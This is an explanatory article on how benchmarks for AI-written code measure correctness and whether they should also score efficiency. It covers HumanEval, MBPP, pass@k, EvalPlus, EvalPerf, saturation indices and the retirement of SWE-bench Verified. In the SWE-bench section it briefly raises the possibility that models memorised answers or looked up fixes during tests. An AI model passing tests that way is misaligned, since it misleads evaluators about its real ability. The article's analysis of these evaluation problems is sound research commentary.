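# Should benchmarks for AI-written code score efficiency as well as correctness? What the saturation of HumanEval-style leaderboards implies

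## What a passing test leaves unmeasured

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks on which researchers compare large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. In the most widely used benchmarks, each task requires one self-contained function or short program, which a grading script runs against a few tests. A program that passes them all counts as a success, however much time, memory or energy it uses. Leading models now pass nearly all the tests on the oldest of these benchmarks, and some researchers have concluded that designers should also score efficiency. Efficiency here means the resources a correct program uses when it runs, not the price of running the model that wrote it.

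Designers can't tell from high scores on an old test alone what the next test should measure. The case for scoring efficiency also depends on claims about programs and measurement, which are easier to follow once the reader knows how existing benchmarks work.

### HumanEval and MBPP

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, released HumanEval together with Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. HumanEval has 164 Python tasks, some of them comparable to simple questions from a software job interview. Each task gives the model a function's name, its arguments and a short description of what it should do, often with examples, and the model writes the body. Unit tests then call the function on given inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Each task has 7.7 tests on average and comes with a correct answer, called the canonical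 solution. The team wrote the tasks by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of the public code on GitHub, which already held solutions to many published problems.

A month later, *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena et al., 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems). Crowd workers with basic Python knowledge wrote its 974 tasks, each with a problem statement, a solution and three tests. The median solution is five lines long. Unlike HumanEval, MBPP includes the tests in the prompt. Some tasks were ambiguous (one asked for the number of squares in a rectangle), so the team checked and edited a subset of 426 by hand.

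Chen and colleagues deliberately chose to evaluate programs by running them. Earlier work had often compared a model's program with a reference text, using measures of word overlap such as BLEU, but two programs can share hardly a line and still do the same thing. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often had higher BLEU scores than right ones. Tests avoid this problem, and software teams also use them to decide whether to accept new code.

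The grading includes a crude time limit. Hugging Face's *code_eval / execute.py*, a script adapted from OpenAI's own grading code, runs each program in a separate process, stops it if it exceeds a set time and records "timed out". The limit, usually a few seconds, mainly protects the grader from endless loops. On most tasks the test inputs are so small that even an inefficient program finishes well within the limit.

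### How pass@k turns tests into a score

A language model chooses its output partly at random, so the same prompt can yield a working program on one attempt and a broken one on the next. The standard score allows for this. It is called pass@k: the probability that at least one of k programs sampled from a model passes all tests of a task, averaged over the tasks. Drawing exactly k programs per task and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number n (200 in their experiments), counted the c programs that passed, and computed for each task

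$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of k programs, picked from the n, that contain no correct program. Subtracting it from one gives the share with at least one correct program.

Suppose a model writes five programs for a task and two of them pass. For k = 1 the formula gives 1 − 3/5 = 0.4, the share of correct programs. For k = 2 there are ten possible pairs, three of which contain only failures, so pass@2 is 0.7. For k = 4 the score is 1, since any four of the programs include at least one that passes. Estimating pass@2 from the success rate, as 1 − (1 − 0.4)² = 0.64, gives too low a score because it allows for picking the same failed program twice. Chen and colleagues show that this bias is systematic.

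The main figure reported is usually pass@1. Evaluators often have the model choose the most likely next token at every step, so they need only one program per task. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) still scores models this way. Each HumanEval task is then worth about 0.6 percentage points. Codex scored 28.8% in 2021, and 70.2% when it had 100 attempts at each task.

Cost has no way into this calculation. A slow correct program raises c by one, and so does a fast one.

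### What a program costs to run

Running time, also called latency, is the most familiar measure of efficiency and the least steady. Le, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* that the same code on the same machine takes a different time on each run because the operating system schedules it differently, the processor's fast local memory holds different data, and other programs are running in the background. The size of the variation depends on the set-up. In *PerfArena*, Rua, Mersha and colleagues (2026) submitted each program five times to LeetCode, a website of programming exercises that times its users' answers. The slowest reading was typically 1.26 times the fastest, and 8.5 times in the worst case. On their own dedicated machine, they let each function warm up, then took seven measurements, calling the function repeatedly for about a second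 each time. Typical variation between measurements of the same LeetCode solution fell to 1.3%.

Peak memory is the largest amount of memory a program occupies at any moment. The operating system records it as the "maximum resident set size", and it varies much less from run to run than running time does. Energy is harder to measure. Many processors have built-in counters, known as RAPL, that estimate the energy the chip has drawn, but they update only about once a millisecond, so a program has to run for much longer than that for the reading to be reliable.

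Instruction count is the number of processor instructions a program executes. It is steadier than elapsed time because other activity on the machine hardly affects it. But it is a less direct measure of speed, since an instruction that waits for data from main memory can take far longer than a simple addition.

All of these quantities depend on the size of the input, and for large inputs their rate of growth usually matters most. Computer scientists write O(n²) for a method whose work grows with the square of the input size n, and O(n³) for one whose work grows with the cube. Doubling the input makes the quadratic method do about four times as much work and the cubic method about eight times. The difference hardly shows on very small inputs. In an example from Le and colleagues, a cubic and a quadratic method both finish within microseconds when working on four items.

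### Two correct answers to one task

Task 40 in the HumanEval dataset, which OpenAI publishes in full, asks for a function named triples_sum_to_zero. It receives a list of whole numbers and must return True if three of them, at different places in the list, add up to zero. The canonical solution tries every triple:

```python
def triples_sum_to_zero(numbers):
    n = len(numbers)
    for i in range(n):
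        for j in range(i + 1, n):
            for k in range(j + 1, n):
                if numbers[i] + numbers[j] + numbers[k] == 0:
                    return True
    return False
```

This is the textbook brute-force method. Code that Princeton University publishes for teaching algorithms counts zero-sum triples with the same three loops.

A faster method needs only pairs. Once a program has looked at two numbers, it knows which third number would bring the sum to zero, and can write that number down and watch for it. Python's "set" suits the purpose, because checking whether a set contains a value takes about the same time however many values it holds. The version below follows one by Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *How Efficient is LLM-Generated Code?*, slightly simplified:

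```python
def triples_sum_to_zero(numbers):
    for i, first in enumerate(numbers):
        wanted = set()
        for second in numbers[i + 1:]:
            if second in wanted:
                return True
            wanted.add(-first - second)
    return False
```

HumanEval has nine tests for this task, and the longest list in them is 2, 4, −5, 3, 9, 7. The triple-checking version finds 2, −5 and 3 on its fifth triple. The set version starts from 2, calculates that 4 would need −6 and that −5 would need 3, then reaches 3 and stops. Both return True after a few steps. Even if a list of six numbers had no solution, the two versions would check at most 20 triples and 15 pairs, respectively.

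The difference in work between the two versions grows with the length of the list. The table shows how much work each version does when no triple sums to zero, so neither can stop early.

| Numbers in the list | Triples to check | Pairs to check | Triples per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 15 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 161,700 | 4,950 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 166,167,000 | 499,500 | 333 |
| 10,000 | about 167 billion | about 50 million | 3,333 |

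Python on an ordinary computer can check perhaps ten or twenty million triples a second, so the triple-checking version would need something like ten seconds for 1,000 numbers, and the set version a fraction of a second. A list of 1,000 positive numbers would work as a stress input, a test input large or awkward enough to make a slow program measurably slower than a fast one. HumanEval has no stress input for this task, and both versions pass all nine tests and earn the same pass@1.

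Which program is more efficient depends on the resource and on the inputs. The set version can use more memory. At 1,000 numbers, its set can hold up to 999 values at a time, while the triple-checking version stores almost nothing beyond the list. The set version may well be slower on a list of six, because looking up a value in a set takes more work than adding two numbers.

### An early statement of the argument

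*On Evaluating the Efficiency of Source Code Generated by LLMs* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, April 2024) argues for scoring efficiency. It begins with another HumanEval task, finding the largest prime number in a list, which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Meta's Code Llama both solved correctly. GPT-3.5's code checked whether a number was prime by trying divisors up to its square root, while Code Llama's code tried every smaller number. Confirming that 1,000,003 is prime takes about a thousand divisions with the first method and about a million with the second.

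The team then ran eleven models on HumanEval and MBPP. Each model had ten attempts at a task, and they timed the first one that passed. This rule, called a correctness gate, is now common in such work and limits speed comparisons to correct programs. They ran the programs on a simulated processor to eliminate timing noise. For each task, they expressed a model's running time as a percentage of the total for all eleven, so an average model would score about 9.1 and a lower score meant faster code. GPT-4 led HumanEval on correctness, with a pass@10 of 98.2%, and scored 8.61 on running time. GPT-3.5 passed fewer tasks (87.2%), but its code was slightly faster (8.35). DeepSeek Coder 33B Instruct wrote the fastest code, at 7.54.

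Niu and colleagues concluded that skill at writing correct code and skill at writing efficient code are independent, but their figures are less clear-cut. Across the eleven models, the correlation between pass@10 and running time works out at about −0.5 on HumanEval, meaning the more capable models tended to write somewhat faster code, and about 0.1 on MBPP, which is close to nothing. Eleven models, several from the same family, are too few to settle the question. The timing also covered only the tasks that every model had solved, 70 of the 164 in HumanEval, and these are likely to be the easier ones.

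When they asked GPT-4 to plan and then carry out an improvement to its own code, the average speed-up was 1.05 times on HumanEval and 1.18 times on easy and medium LeetCode problems. They attributed the smaller gain on HumanEval partly to simpler tasks and partly to test inputs too small to show the benefit of a better algorithm.

The study's models are several generations old, and its rankings don't show how the models available in late 2026 compare, although *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review, still lists it among the field's efficiency evaluations. The paper's introduction gives GPT-4's pass@1 on HumanEval as 67%, so researchers were calling for efficiency scores when correctness scores could still rise substantially. The proposal therefore doesn't depend on saturation, though saturation made it more pressing.

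### Four claims to test

Rua and colleagues put forward the current version of the argument for scoring efficiency in November 2026, with a public leaderboard that ranks models by the time, memory and energy their correct code uses. The argument consists of four largely independent claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

1. Correctness scores no longer separate the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, name HumanEval as a benchmark that saturated rapidly, meaning roughly that the top models score near its ceiling and too close together to rank. The claim is about particular benchmarks at particular dates, so published scores can confirm or refute it. It also matters whether stricter tests of correctness, such as those of the later version HumanEval+, would spread the models out again. If they would, saturation is no special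 reason to turn to efficiency.

2. Correct programs differ in what they cost to run. The two versions of triples_sum_to_zero show that this can happen. The argument needs it to happen in practice, between the programs that competing models write for the same task in the same language. Rua and colleagues report that on 99 LeetCode problems the slowest of 13 models wrote code that took 1.6 times as long as the fastest model's. They had picked those problems because users' solutions varied widely in speed, so the figure does not describe programming tasks in general.

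3. Benchmarks can measure the difference reliably. That takes repeated runs, inputs large enough to bring out a better algorithm, and a sound point of comparison. A natural check is to time the fast reference, the solution that a benchmark offers as an efficient way to do the task, against the ordinary canonical solution. If the fast reference does not come out ahead by more than the noise, the benchmark is unlikely to detect an efficient program from a model either.

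4. The difference matters to the people choosing a model. Qiu and colleagues point to faster response, higher throughput and lower energy use in real applications. Rua and colleagues add the sheer volume of generated code, citing Google's figures that AI wrote more than 25% of its new code in late 2024 and 75% in 2026, and they offer their leaderboard as a way to choose a model by language and resource instead of by pass rate or price. For this to hold, efficiency scores would have to lead some buyers to a different model than correctness and price do, and a model's results on short functions would have to carry over to the large programs that developers actually maintain.

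## The EvalPlus leaderboard: stricter tests, the same question

If HumanEval no longer separates the best models because its tests are too easy to pass, an obvious remedy is to write harder tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, software that gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests, creating HumanEval+. The team later gave MBPP about 35 times as many, creating MBPP+. Their public leaderboard ranks models on both.

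One of ChatGPT's programs shows why EvalPlus added stricter tests to HumanEval. HumanEval's task 58 asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program found the common elements and sorted them, but then converted the result to a Python set, which does not keep items in order. The program passed all of HumanEval's tests, even though it returned 8, 1, 6 when both lists were 6, 8, 1.

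### How EvalPlus makes new tests

EvalPlus first prompts ChatGPT for test inputs. Each prompt contains a correct solution to the task, a few existing inputs and an instruction to write difficult or unusual ones. Three prompts produce about 30 "seed" inputs per task.

Asking a large model for thousands more inputs would be slow and expensive, so a simple program generates the rest through what software testers call mutation. It picks an input at random, makes a small change that suits the data type, and returns the result to the pool for further changes. It raises or lowers whole numbers by one. In a list, it removes an item, repeats one or adds an altered copy of one, and it changes strings in much the same way. Within an hour, the program adds 1,000 inputs for each task.

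Some mutated inputs make no sense for the task, such as a negative number where only positive ones can occur. The team therefore wrote conditions, called contracts, for 83 of the 164 tasks, and EvalPlus discards any input that breaks a contract.

Each input also needs an expected output, which EvalPlus gets by running a trusted solution rather than by asking a language model. It then compares this output with that of the program under test. A mistake in the trusted solution would make correct programs fail, so the team rewrote and tested the solutions to all 164 tasks.

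EvalPlus raised the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764. (Chen and colleagues had put the original average at 7.7. The higher figure includes four tasks that check a function on 100 or so random inputs.) Most of the added tests are redundant. EvalPlus also has a much smaller set, with about 16 tests per task, that still exposed the wrong programs other models had written, ran the same branches of code and caught the same deliberately planted bugs. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on this set, close to its 76.2% on the full one. When the tests were chosen only to run every branch of the code, it scored 86.0%. A few well-chosen inputs therefore catch most of the errors that the full set catches, and running every branch of a program is a poor guide to whether it is correct.

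### What the new tests caught

Liu and colleagues tested 26 models, and almost all of them scored lower on the stricter tests. GPT-4 fell from 88.4% (145 solved tasks) to 76.2% (125), and ChatGPT fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. The largest relative falls were 19.3% for pass@1 and 28.9% for pass@100. Because these percentages are relative to a model's old score, a weak model can show a large fall after losing only a few tasks. When each model wrote a single program per task, the largest relative fall was 23.1%, for InCoder 6.7B, which went from 26 solved tasks to 20.

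The team also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's canonical solutions, 11% of the total. Ten had faulty logic and five mishandled edge cases such as an empty list. The solution to a date-checking task, for instance, rejected December 31 because a missing pair of brackets applied the 30-day limit to every month. The other three were too slow on inputs of reasonable size. Researchers who measure speed against HumanEval's canonical solutions are therefore comparing models with code that was not written for speed and that, in three cases, is slow enough to count as a defect.

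The effect on rankings was smaller than the paper suggests. In its main example, two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, trailed or tied ChatGPT on HumanEval but beat it on HumanEval+, with 64.6% and 67.1% against 63.4%. In leaderboard data that EvalPlus had published by early 2024, ChatGPT's HumanEval+ score is 66.5%, while its score on the original tests is unchanged. That puts it ahead of WizardCoder again and one task behind Phind. GPT-4 also gained three points, to 79.3%. The most likely cause is that EvalPlus had corrected HumanEval+ in the meantime. Its release notes list fixes to the inputs, contracts or reference solutions of more than a dozen HumanEval tasks, as well as a change to the time limits.

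Among the 68 models in that copy, the stricter tests didn't spread the leaders out. The gap between the first and tenth models was 14.0 points on HumanEval and 12.2 points on HumanEval+. GPT-4 led on the original tests, while the newer GPT-4 Turbo led by four tasks on the stricter ones. The next five models kept their order. The stricter tests mainly lowered everyone's score, which left more room for improvement.

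MBPP+ had a similar effect. In the same data, GPT-4 Turbo scored 83.5% with MBPP's original tests and 70.7% with the new ones. Part of that drop also came from flaws in the benchmark. In April 2024 the team removed 21 broken tasks and expected scores to rise by about four points, more than the gap between many models ranked next to each other.

### Where speed comes in

EvalPlus takes some account of running time through a stricter time limit. HumanEval's default allowed three seconds for all of a task's tests together. That would not work with hundreds of tests per task, so Liu and colleagues limited each test to four times the trusted solution's running time or 200 milliseconds, whichever is longer. One of the tasks they list as hardest for the models has "efficiency requirements" and asks for the n-th Fibonacci number that is also prime.

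On most tasks the limit has no such effect, because the inputs are small. The brute-force version of triples_sum_to_zero can check perhaps two to four million triples in 200 milliseconds, enough for a list of 230 to 290 numbers in which no triple sums to zero. HumanEval's own lists are far shorter, and mutation changes a list by about one item at a time, so it is not especially likely to produce a list of hundreds. If the trusted solution is also slow, the limit rises. Later versions made the limits adjustable, with conservative defaults.

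A program that exceeds the time limit counts as wrong, but programs that finish within it get no extra credit for speed. The stricter tests measure correctness more accurately without adding a separate measure of efficiency.

### The leaderboard as a reader finds it

The EvalPlus leaderboard ranks models by pass@1 with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. Symbols show whether a model answered in a chat setting or continued the code, and how much of its training data is public. HumanEval has been on the internet since 2021, so models may have trained on its tasks. According to EvalPlus, "Model providers have the responsibility to avoid data contamination," but outsiders can search for the tasks when the training data is public.

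In 2024 the same team built EvalPerf, a benchmark of 118 tasks, each with a stress input. A later copy of the EvalPlus leaderboard has a banner above the ranking that reads "Beyond correctness, how's their code efficiency?" and links to EvalPerf. EvalPerf has its own leaderboard, and its efficiency scores don't affect the main EvalPlus ranking. Further down the page, the team recommends consulting a diverse set of other benchmarks.

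The leaderboard's notes list the versions of its datasets but not the date of its last update. They still describe MBPP+ version 0.2.0 as having 399 tasks, although that version cut the number to 378. The team last released a new version of the software on October 20, 2024, but Ecosyste.ms' *evalplus*, a page of statistics about the project, indicates that developers were still changing the code in 2025.

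The models listed also date from an earlier period. The early-2024 data covers models from GPT-Neo and GPT-J, both from 2021, to GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Code Llama 70B, including many small open models. The example commands in the software's instructions name GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the notes on the efficiency leaderboard mention OpenAI's o1 series, which appeared in September 2024. The leaderboard is best read as a record of the models of 2023 and 2024, not as a guide to choosing one in late 2026.

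### Do leaderboards direct attention?

Supporters of efficiency scoring often argue that researchers and companies work on whatever leaderboards measure, so ranking by correctness alone leads them to neglect speed. There is good evidence that people pay attention to the EvalPlus ranking, which is one part of this argument.

Developers asked for their models to be added to the EvalPlus leaderboard, which was open to such requests. Of the 194 issues Ecosyste.ms counted in the project's public tracker, 90 were labeled "model eval", by far the most common label. Some companies also published their own HumanEval+ scores. LLM Stats' *HumanEval+* page collects developers' figures for nine models, including ones from Microsoft and IBM. A companion page, LLM Stats' *EvalPlus*, has four more entries, with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Base in first place and models from Alibaba below it.

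Researchers also took it up. In its March 2026 edition, Paper Digest, which ranks papers by influence, put the study by Liu and colleagues tenth among papers from NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference. Even work on efficiency uses the correctness scores as a reference point. *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation* (2024), the paper behind EvalPerf, plots each model's efficiency against its pass@1 on HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

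It is much harder to establish whether this attention held back efficiency. Qiu and colleagues attribute the inefficiency of generated code to research that concentrated on correctness, partly because there was no rigorous way to evaluate efficiency. *COFFE* (2025), another efficiency benchmark, likewise contrasts the many efforts to improve and measure correctness with the small amount of work on running time. Both papers describe the gap that their own benchmark is meant to fill, and neither tests what caused it. Models might write slow code because much of the code they learned from is slow, or because simple methods are easier to get right, a possibility that Qiu and colleagues raise themselves.

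Some evidence also suggests that correctness rankings did not crowd out work on other qualities. *Beyond Passing Tests*, by Prashank Kadam, collects 628 studies of techniques to make generated code more efficient, more secure or easier to maintain. Nearly all date from 2024 or later, when correctness leaderboards were prominent, and the yearly number more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. But only 70 of the 628 studies measured any quality other than the one they set out to improve.

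Research on other leaderboards shows that they can direct what people work on, as the argument requires. *The Trust Paradox* (2026), a study of how computer scientists use leaderboards, cites ImageNet (image recognition) and GLUE (language understanding) as shared benchmarks that quickly focused collective effort. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) uses a mathematical model of competing firms to show that judging them all on one benchmark can steer their investment toward the same capabilities.

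The most concrete evidence comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an investigation of Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Under an undisclosed policy, a few favoured companies could test many variants of a model privately and release only the best one. EvalPlus's tests are public, so any company can run them as often as it likes without such an arrangement. Jain, Han and colleagues (2025) built *LiveCodeBench*, a benchmark that keeps adding new problems, and reported that models may be overfitting to HumanEval, doing better on its tasks than on comparable new ones. That would fit with developers tuning their models to the benchmark, but it could also result from accidental contamination.

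Companies also influence what researchers examine through the benchmarks they choose to report. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) selected benchmarks to check for errors by including every one that at least two of five companies had cited in the headline results of their model releases.

By 2026 the leading companies had largely turned from EvalPlus to other benchmarks, so any influence leaderboards have on their priorities now comes mostly from those. According to Kadam, their announcements most often feature Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, which give an AI agent long tasks to carry out at a command line or in an existing code base. Kadam calls HumanEval+ and MBPP+ "legacy anchors", useful mainly for comparison with earlier work. *SLR-Eval* (2026) surveys 39 releases from six companies in the year to October 21, 2026, which together reported results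 on 26 public coding benchmarks. In 24 of these, each task specifies the required behaviour in advance and the grading checks whether the model achieves it. The survey doesn't separate speed from other kinds of required behaviour, so it doesn't show how many companies reported on efficiency.

### One team, two rankings

The EvalPlus team published both a correctness ranking and an efficiency ranking, and the available evidence suggests that far more people used the correctness ranking. The companies' figures on LLM Stats and the Paper Digest ranking all concern correctness. Even the team's own overview page, EvalPlus' *Benchmarks*, lists HumanEval+, MBPP+ and a benchmark for understanding whole code repositories, but not EvalPerf. None of these sources counts users, and the software's download figures cover both rankings together. The correctness benchmark also had a head start of more than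 a year.

Cost may explain part of the difference. A HumanEval+ score takes 164 programs, one for each task. The instructions for EvalPerf call for 100 programs per task, or 11,800 in all, and for administrator rights on the computer so that the software can read the processor's instruction counter. On its efficiency leaderboard, *Evaluating LLMs for Efficient Code Generation*, the EvalPlus team says it halved the number of programs for the o1 models to save money. Developers may have stopped at the correctness score because it was so much cheaper to produce, so low uptake doesn't show that they were indifferent to efficiency.

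### HumanEval+ scores in 2026

The room for improvement that the stricter tests created has mostly gone. The table gives pass@1 on HumanEval+ for models from 2023 to 2026.

| Model | HumanEval+ | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (May 2023) | 79.3% | EvalPlus |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 81.7% | EvalPlus |
| Granite 3.3 8B Base (2025) | 86.1% | LLM Stats |
| Phi 4 Reasoning (2025) | 92.9% | LLM Stats |
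| gpt-oss-120b | 81.3% | *Beyond Passing Tests* |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 89.2% | *Beyond Passing Tests* |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.1% | *Beyond Passing Tests* |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.4% | *Beyond Passing Tests* |

The figures come from different set-ups, so small differences between sources mean little. The last four rows can be compared with one another because Kadam ran those models in October 2026 under one protocol and averaged three runs.

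Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B are about half a task apart on HumanEval+. Opus 5.5 is a closed model from Anthropic, and Gemma is an open model from Google, small enough to run on a single powerful machine. On programming contests held after July 1, 2026, too late to be in either model's training data, Opus 5.5 solved 69.8% of the problems and Gemma solved 27.7%. The HumanEval+ scores don't reflect this very large difference in ability. Kadam thinks models have probably seen the HumanEval+ tasks in training, which would help explain why the scores are so close.

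How an evaluator uses a model now affects the score more than which of these two models they choose. Opus 5.5 reached 99.1% when Kadam asked it for good-quality code and kept the best of four attempts, but only 89.5% when it criticised and revised its own answers. The stricter tests kept correctness scores useful for a few more years, but they no longer give a meaningful ranking of the top models.

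The scores also indicate little about speed. In the same experiments, gpt-oss-120b came last of the four models on HumanEval+ but had the highest efficiency score on EvalPerf, 79.4 out of 100. Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B tied at 78.1.

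## When a coding benchmark stops separating models

On HumanEval+, Claude Opus 5.5 and the much weaker Gemma 4 31B now score within about half a task of each other. When a benchmark looks saturated like this, scores can be bunched near the top for several reasons, and each requires a different response.

### A definition and an index

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its top models' scores are near the highest that any model has reached and so close together that the differences could be chance. If the scores are close together but not near the highest, the benchmark has stagnated. The top models may all be failing the same hard tasks, and better models could spread the scores out again. The definition doesn't use human performance, because models can exceed human level and still differ measurably from one another.

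To put a number on the first condition, they compare the gap between the first and fifth models with the gap that chance could produce. A score s is the share of tasks a model solves. Its standard error, or typical chance variation, depends on the score and on the number of tasks n:

$$\text{SE}(s) \approx \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = n^{0.5}$$

The textbook formula divides by n itself. Akhtar and colleagues divide by its square root, the "effective" test size, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen tasks to several hundred thousand. With the full number, the largest benchmarks would have tiny standard errors and would hardly ever count as saturated. The standard error of the gap between the first score s₁ and the fifth score s₅ is

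$$\text{SE}_\Delta = \sqrt{\text{SE}(s_1)^2 + \text{SE}(s_5)^2}$$

Dividing the gap by this error gives the normalised range R, and the saturation index follows from R:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}_\Delta}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

If the first and fifth models have the same score, R is 0 and the index is 1. The index falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call values of at least 0.7 "high" and at least 0.9 "very high", and count benchmarks in either range as saturated. They call values below 0.3 "low" and below 0.01 "very low".

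### The index on real scores

Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the model has to change the project's code so that hidden tests pass. On Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) leaderboard, last updated on September 1, 2026, the top five models scored 97.0%, 96.4%, 96.2%, 95.6% and 95.4%, all with the same simple agent software.

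The square root of 500 is about 22.4, so the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.97 \times 0.03 + 0.954 \times 0.046}{22.4}} \approx 0.057$$

The gap is 0.016, so R is about 0.28 and the index is about 0.92, which is very high. If the formula uses all 500 tasks, the standard error drops to 0.012, R rises to 1.32 and the index falls to 0.17, which is low.

The table repeats the calculation for other benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues give the square-root values for LiveBench (a general test that regularly gets new questions), MATH-500 (mathematics problems) and LiveCodeBench, and the full-size values follow from their figures. The HumanEval-sized row is hypothetical.

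| Benchmark | Tasks | Gap, first to fifth | Index, square root of n | Index, full n | R, full n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 1.6 points | 0.92 | 0.17 | 1.3 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 point | 0.92 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| HumanEval-sized test, 97% to 93% | 164 | 4.0 points | 0.80 | 0.06 | 1.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | under 0.01 | 2.9 |

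A conventional test at the 95% level treats two scores as different when R exceeds 1.96. For SWE-bench Verified, R is below 1.96 with either test size, so the first and fifth models are statistically indistinguishable even though the label changes from "very high" to "low". LiveCodeBench's top models are indistinguishable if its 1,000 tasks count as 32, but clearly different if they count as 1,000.

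Some reduction is reasonable, since tasks from the same few projects are not fully independent, but the square root is a convention. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full test size instead, the order of the benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same category. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for classifying any one of them.

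The hypothetical row also shows that a lead of 97% to 93% on HumanEval could be due to chance, even when all 164 tasks are counted. The same lead on 500 tasks would give an R of 2.9, which is too large to be due to chance. The formula treats the models' scores as independent, but all the models face the same tasks, so evaluators can reduce the noise by comparing them task by task.

The second condition, closeness to the ceiling, has little effect on the index because Akhtar and colleagues define the ceiling as the best observed score, which the top model always reaches. LiveBench has an index of 0.99 although its best models score only about 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues describe as stagnation. Any count of saturated benchmarks based on the index therefore includes some that have merely stagnated.

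### Which benchmarks saturate

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks, including HumanEval, SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench. They took most of the 60 from the reports that large AI developers publish with their models. Twenty-nine of the benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated (54.5% of those over five years old, compared with 42.9% of those under two), but this trend is not statistically significant on its own. In a regression that included many properties, age and the number of tasks were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The result for the number of tasks is partly built in, because the index formula gives a larger test a lower value for the same scores. After adjustment for age, how often researchers cited a benchmark made no clear difference.

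Benchmarks with public test data saturated about as often as those with private test data. The team concludes that keeping test data private does little on its own to prevent saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

The evidence on expert curation is more encouraging. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and some, such as the reasoning tests ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, have gone years without saturating. But the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, and experts may simply write harder questions. HumanEval also saturated even though its tasks were written by hand.

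Age also confounds other comparisons. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks with documented faults were more saturated, but they were also about 21 months older, and researchers may have had more time to find faults in them. The study describes which benchmarks have saturated but can't establish which design choices would have prevented saturation.

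### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks from the original 2023 SWE-bench, with three engineers reviewing each task, and kept the 500 that seemed clear and fairly tested. Scores on those 500 tasks became a standard part of new model announcements.

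By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the models or the tasks caused the slowdown. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

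The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that required details the task description never mentioned. In one task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called get_annotation. The description never gives that name, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests checked for behaviour beyond what the description asked for. One task from SymPy, a mathematics library, described one bug, but its tests covered three.

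The second problem was contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. SWE-bench takes its tasks from public projects that many model developers train on. OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models for up to 15 rounds per task to test what they had memorized. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. Gemini could do this from a task's ID alone. This is strong evidence that the models were trained on some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores.

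Overly strict tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, so a single score can hide both. The 59.4% that OpenAI's engineers judged extremely difficult or impossible comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If all 82 were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. Six months later, Claude Opus 5 reached 97.0% on Vals AI's leaderboard. It failed 15 tasks, so it passed at least 67 of the 82.

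Opus 5 may have remembered the answers, or used each project's conventions to guess the names and behaviour that the tests required. The engineers may also have been too pessimistic. In some set-ups, a model could look up the fix during the test. Epoch AI, a research group, blocks network access and deletes each project's later history to prevent this, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. We can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

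Vals AI has archived the benchmark as saturated and no longer runs new models on it. Epoch AI labels it "Flawed", although it had earlier estimated that only 5–10% of the tasks contained errors.

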